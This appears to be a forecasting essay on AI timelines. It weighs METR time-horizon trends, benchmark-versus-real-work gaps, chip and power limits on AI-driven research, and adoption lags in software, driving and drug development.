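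Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that the best models' time horizon on software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had given a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the period since 2023. The best public models now have a time horizon of up to 27 hours. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the autumn of 2028.

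The starting point of this projection matters less than the pace. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that would move the 2028 date by only about four months.

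A year-long time horizon would not mean that AI could do a year of someone's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people METR uses for comparison know as little about the project as a new hire, and that real work is messier than METR's test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

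A 33-fold gap is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's pace. If real work lags behind the tests by a constant 18 months, the capability date moves from 2028 to 2030. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the delay could be far longer, though the evidence covers only four months.

Erdil doubts that AI can speed up its own development much, because researchers also need chips for their experiments. More chips need more power, and Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* reports waits of two to four years for large transformers and up to about seven years for gas turbines. AI could partly make up for a shortage of chips by skipping unhelpful experiments, but only if it can judge which ones are worth running.

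So far AI has done worse on tests of judgment than on coding. Models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, and Newsroom America reported that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The most direct evidence on the chip limit comes from Anthropic, where METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. If AI caused just over half of the gain, it made the whole process about 1.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, AI must then have been able to speed up at least a third of the original work.

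*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes that the result rules out the strongest claims about scarce chips, but that chips could still become the limit later. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, even without a runaway loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher but warns of many potential bottlenecks.

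None of this evidence involves a clinical trial or a fatigue test. Drug and material lags are therefore little help in predicting when AI will be able to do AI research, though they are much more informative about what happens when AI is applied to medicine.

### Adoption and competition

ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users less than three years after its launch. It could spread that fast because people already had phones and computers, whereas electricity required wires and new factories. Some of Barnett's critics argued that AI able to do a whole job would spread even faster, because a company could adopt it without reorganising, just as it can hire a skilled immigrant. That may be true, but until AI can do every part of a job, companies have to divide the work between people and AI, so electricity is the better comparison.

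Competition between states should also shorten lags, since a country that keeps out cheap and capable AI may lose business to one that lets it in. Regulators do respond to rivals. In 2026, the FDA cited China's faster Phase I trials while planning changes to its own rules. But competition doesn't always loosen regulation. Many countries kept strict rules on nuclear power for decades although they needed the energy.

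### Choosing the reference class

Drugs and aircraft are among the slowest products to reach the market, partly because mistakes with them kill people. Comparing AI to them therefore suggests a long lag, while comparing it to spreadsheets or messaging apps suggests a lag of only a few years. In either case, the forecaster probably expected that result before choosing the comparison.

General-purpose technologies are a fairer comparison than drugs and materials for the economy as a whole, and they still suggest a long wait. *Big tech transitions are slow (with implications for AI)* notes that agriculture took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, and guesses that AI will take decades. Industry did spread faster than agriculture, but two cases are too few to show how much faster the next transition will be.

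Like drugs, frontier AI may be dangerous to get wrong, and governments could decide to regulate it the same way. Its lag therefore depends partly on political choices, which no one can predict from a list of past technologies. To estimate the lag in a single field, it is safer to look at what people in that field would have to wait for.

### One capability date, three lags

Suppose AI can do any software task, drive anywhere and design drugs that always work at the start of 2030. The table adds to that date the delays that would follow, each taken from a measured case.

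| Field | Measured waits | Total years | End of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.6 years from the end of GPT-4's main training to release, then 2.9 from ChatGPT's launch to 800 million weekly users | 3.5 | Wide use, mid-2033 |
| Driving | 0.7 years for Waymo's permission to charge in San Francisco, then 4.1 for fleets to grow a thousandfold at Waymo's 2023–2025 pace | 4.8 | One in ten American road miles, late 2034 |
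| Medicine | 1.0 year from rentosertib's selection to its first human test, 8.3 from first human test to approval (median), then 0.8 to US reimbursement | 10.1 | First new drugs reach patients, early 2040 |

The driving figure is optimistic. Waymo's weekly rides grew 25-fold in 23 months, but from a very low level. Driving one in ten American miles would take almost six million cars, each driving as much as Waymo's do now. That is more than a third of the new cars Americans buy in a year. If Waymo's fleet doubled only once a year, reaching that size would take nearly 11 years.

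The wait for a new drug could be shorter or longer than in the table, depending on the disease. A drug that matched sotorasib's 2.8 years from first human test to approval would reach patients in 2034, while one for a disease that progresses slowly could arrive well after 2040. The wait for software could also be longer than in the table, because asking a chatbot a question once a week does not change much about how a company works.

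Assuming that AI becomes capable in every field at the same time understates the delay in driving and medicine, because developers in both need physical data to reach that capability. Even so, slow trials would hardly delay the economic transformation. Americans spend less than 3% of national income on drugs, and offices and factories can use AI without new drugs. The economy could change a great deal before the first drug designed in 2030 reached a patient.

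Uncertainty about when AI will reach these capabilities is also larger than most of these lags. The AI Futures Project's range for the self-improvement loop ends around 2035, and Erdil's median for remote work is 2045. Adding the software lag of three and a half years to either date would still leave them years apart.

### What would change each side's mind

Most of the disagreement comes down to four questions that future evidence could help to answer.

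| Question | Evidence for long timelines | Evidence for short timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Does skill at checkable tasks carry over to messy work? | Horizons in real work keep growing more slowly than METR's | They grow as fast as METR's, and experts start using AI-designed tests |
| Do chips limit AI research? | Progress slows although AI does more of the research | Progress speeds up well beyond twice the old pace without faster growth in chips |
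| Do slow tasks hold back the whole economy? | Growth stays near 2% after AI takes over most remote work | Growth passes 5% while people still do most physical work |
| Do companies use what AI can do? | Lightly regulated office work changes little within five years | Companies hand over whole jobs within two or three years |

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It warns that AI progress on other work, including messy work, may not have sped up as much. OpenAI and Google already collect the data that would show whether it has.

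Forecasts based on METR's trend have held up so far. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, but in March Cotra decided that this was much too low. METR reported 27 hours in November, but it used a new and harder set of tasks, so the result is only loosely comparable to the forecast. Evidence on economic growth will take longer, because it can appear only after AI has taken over a large share of the work.
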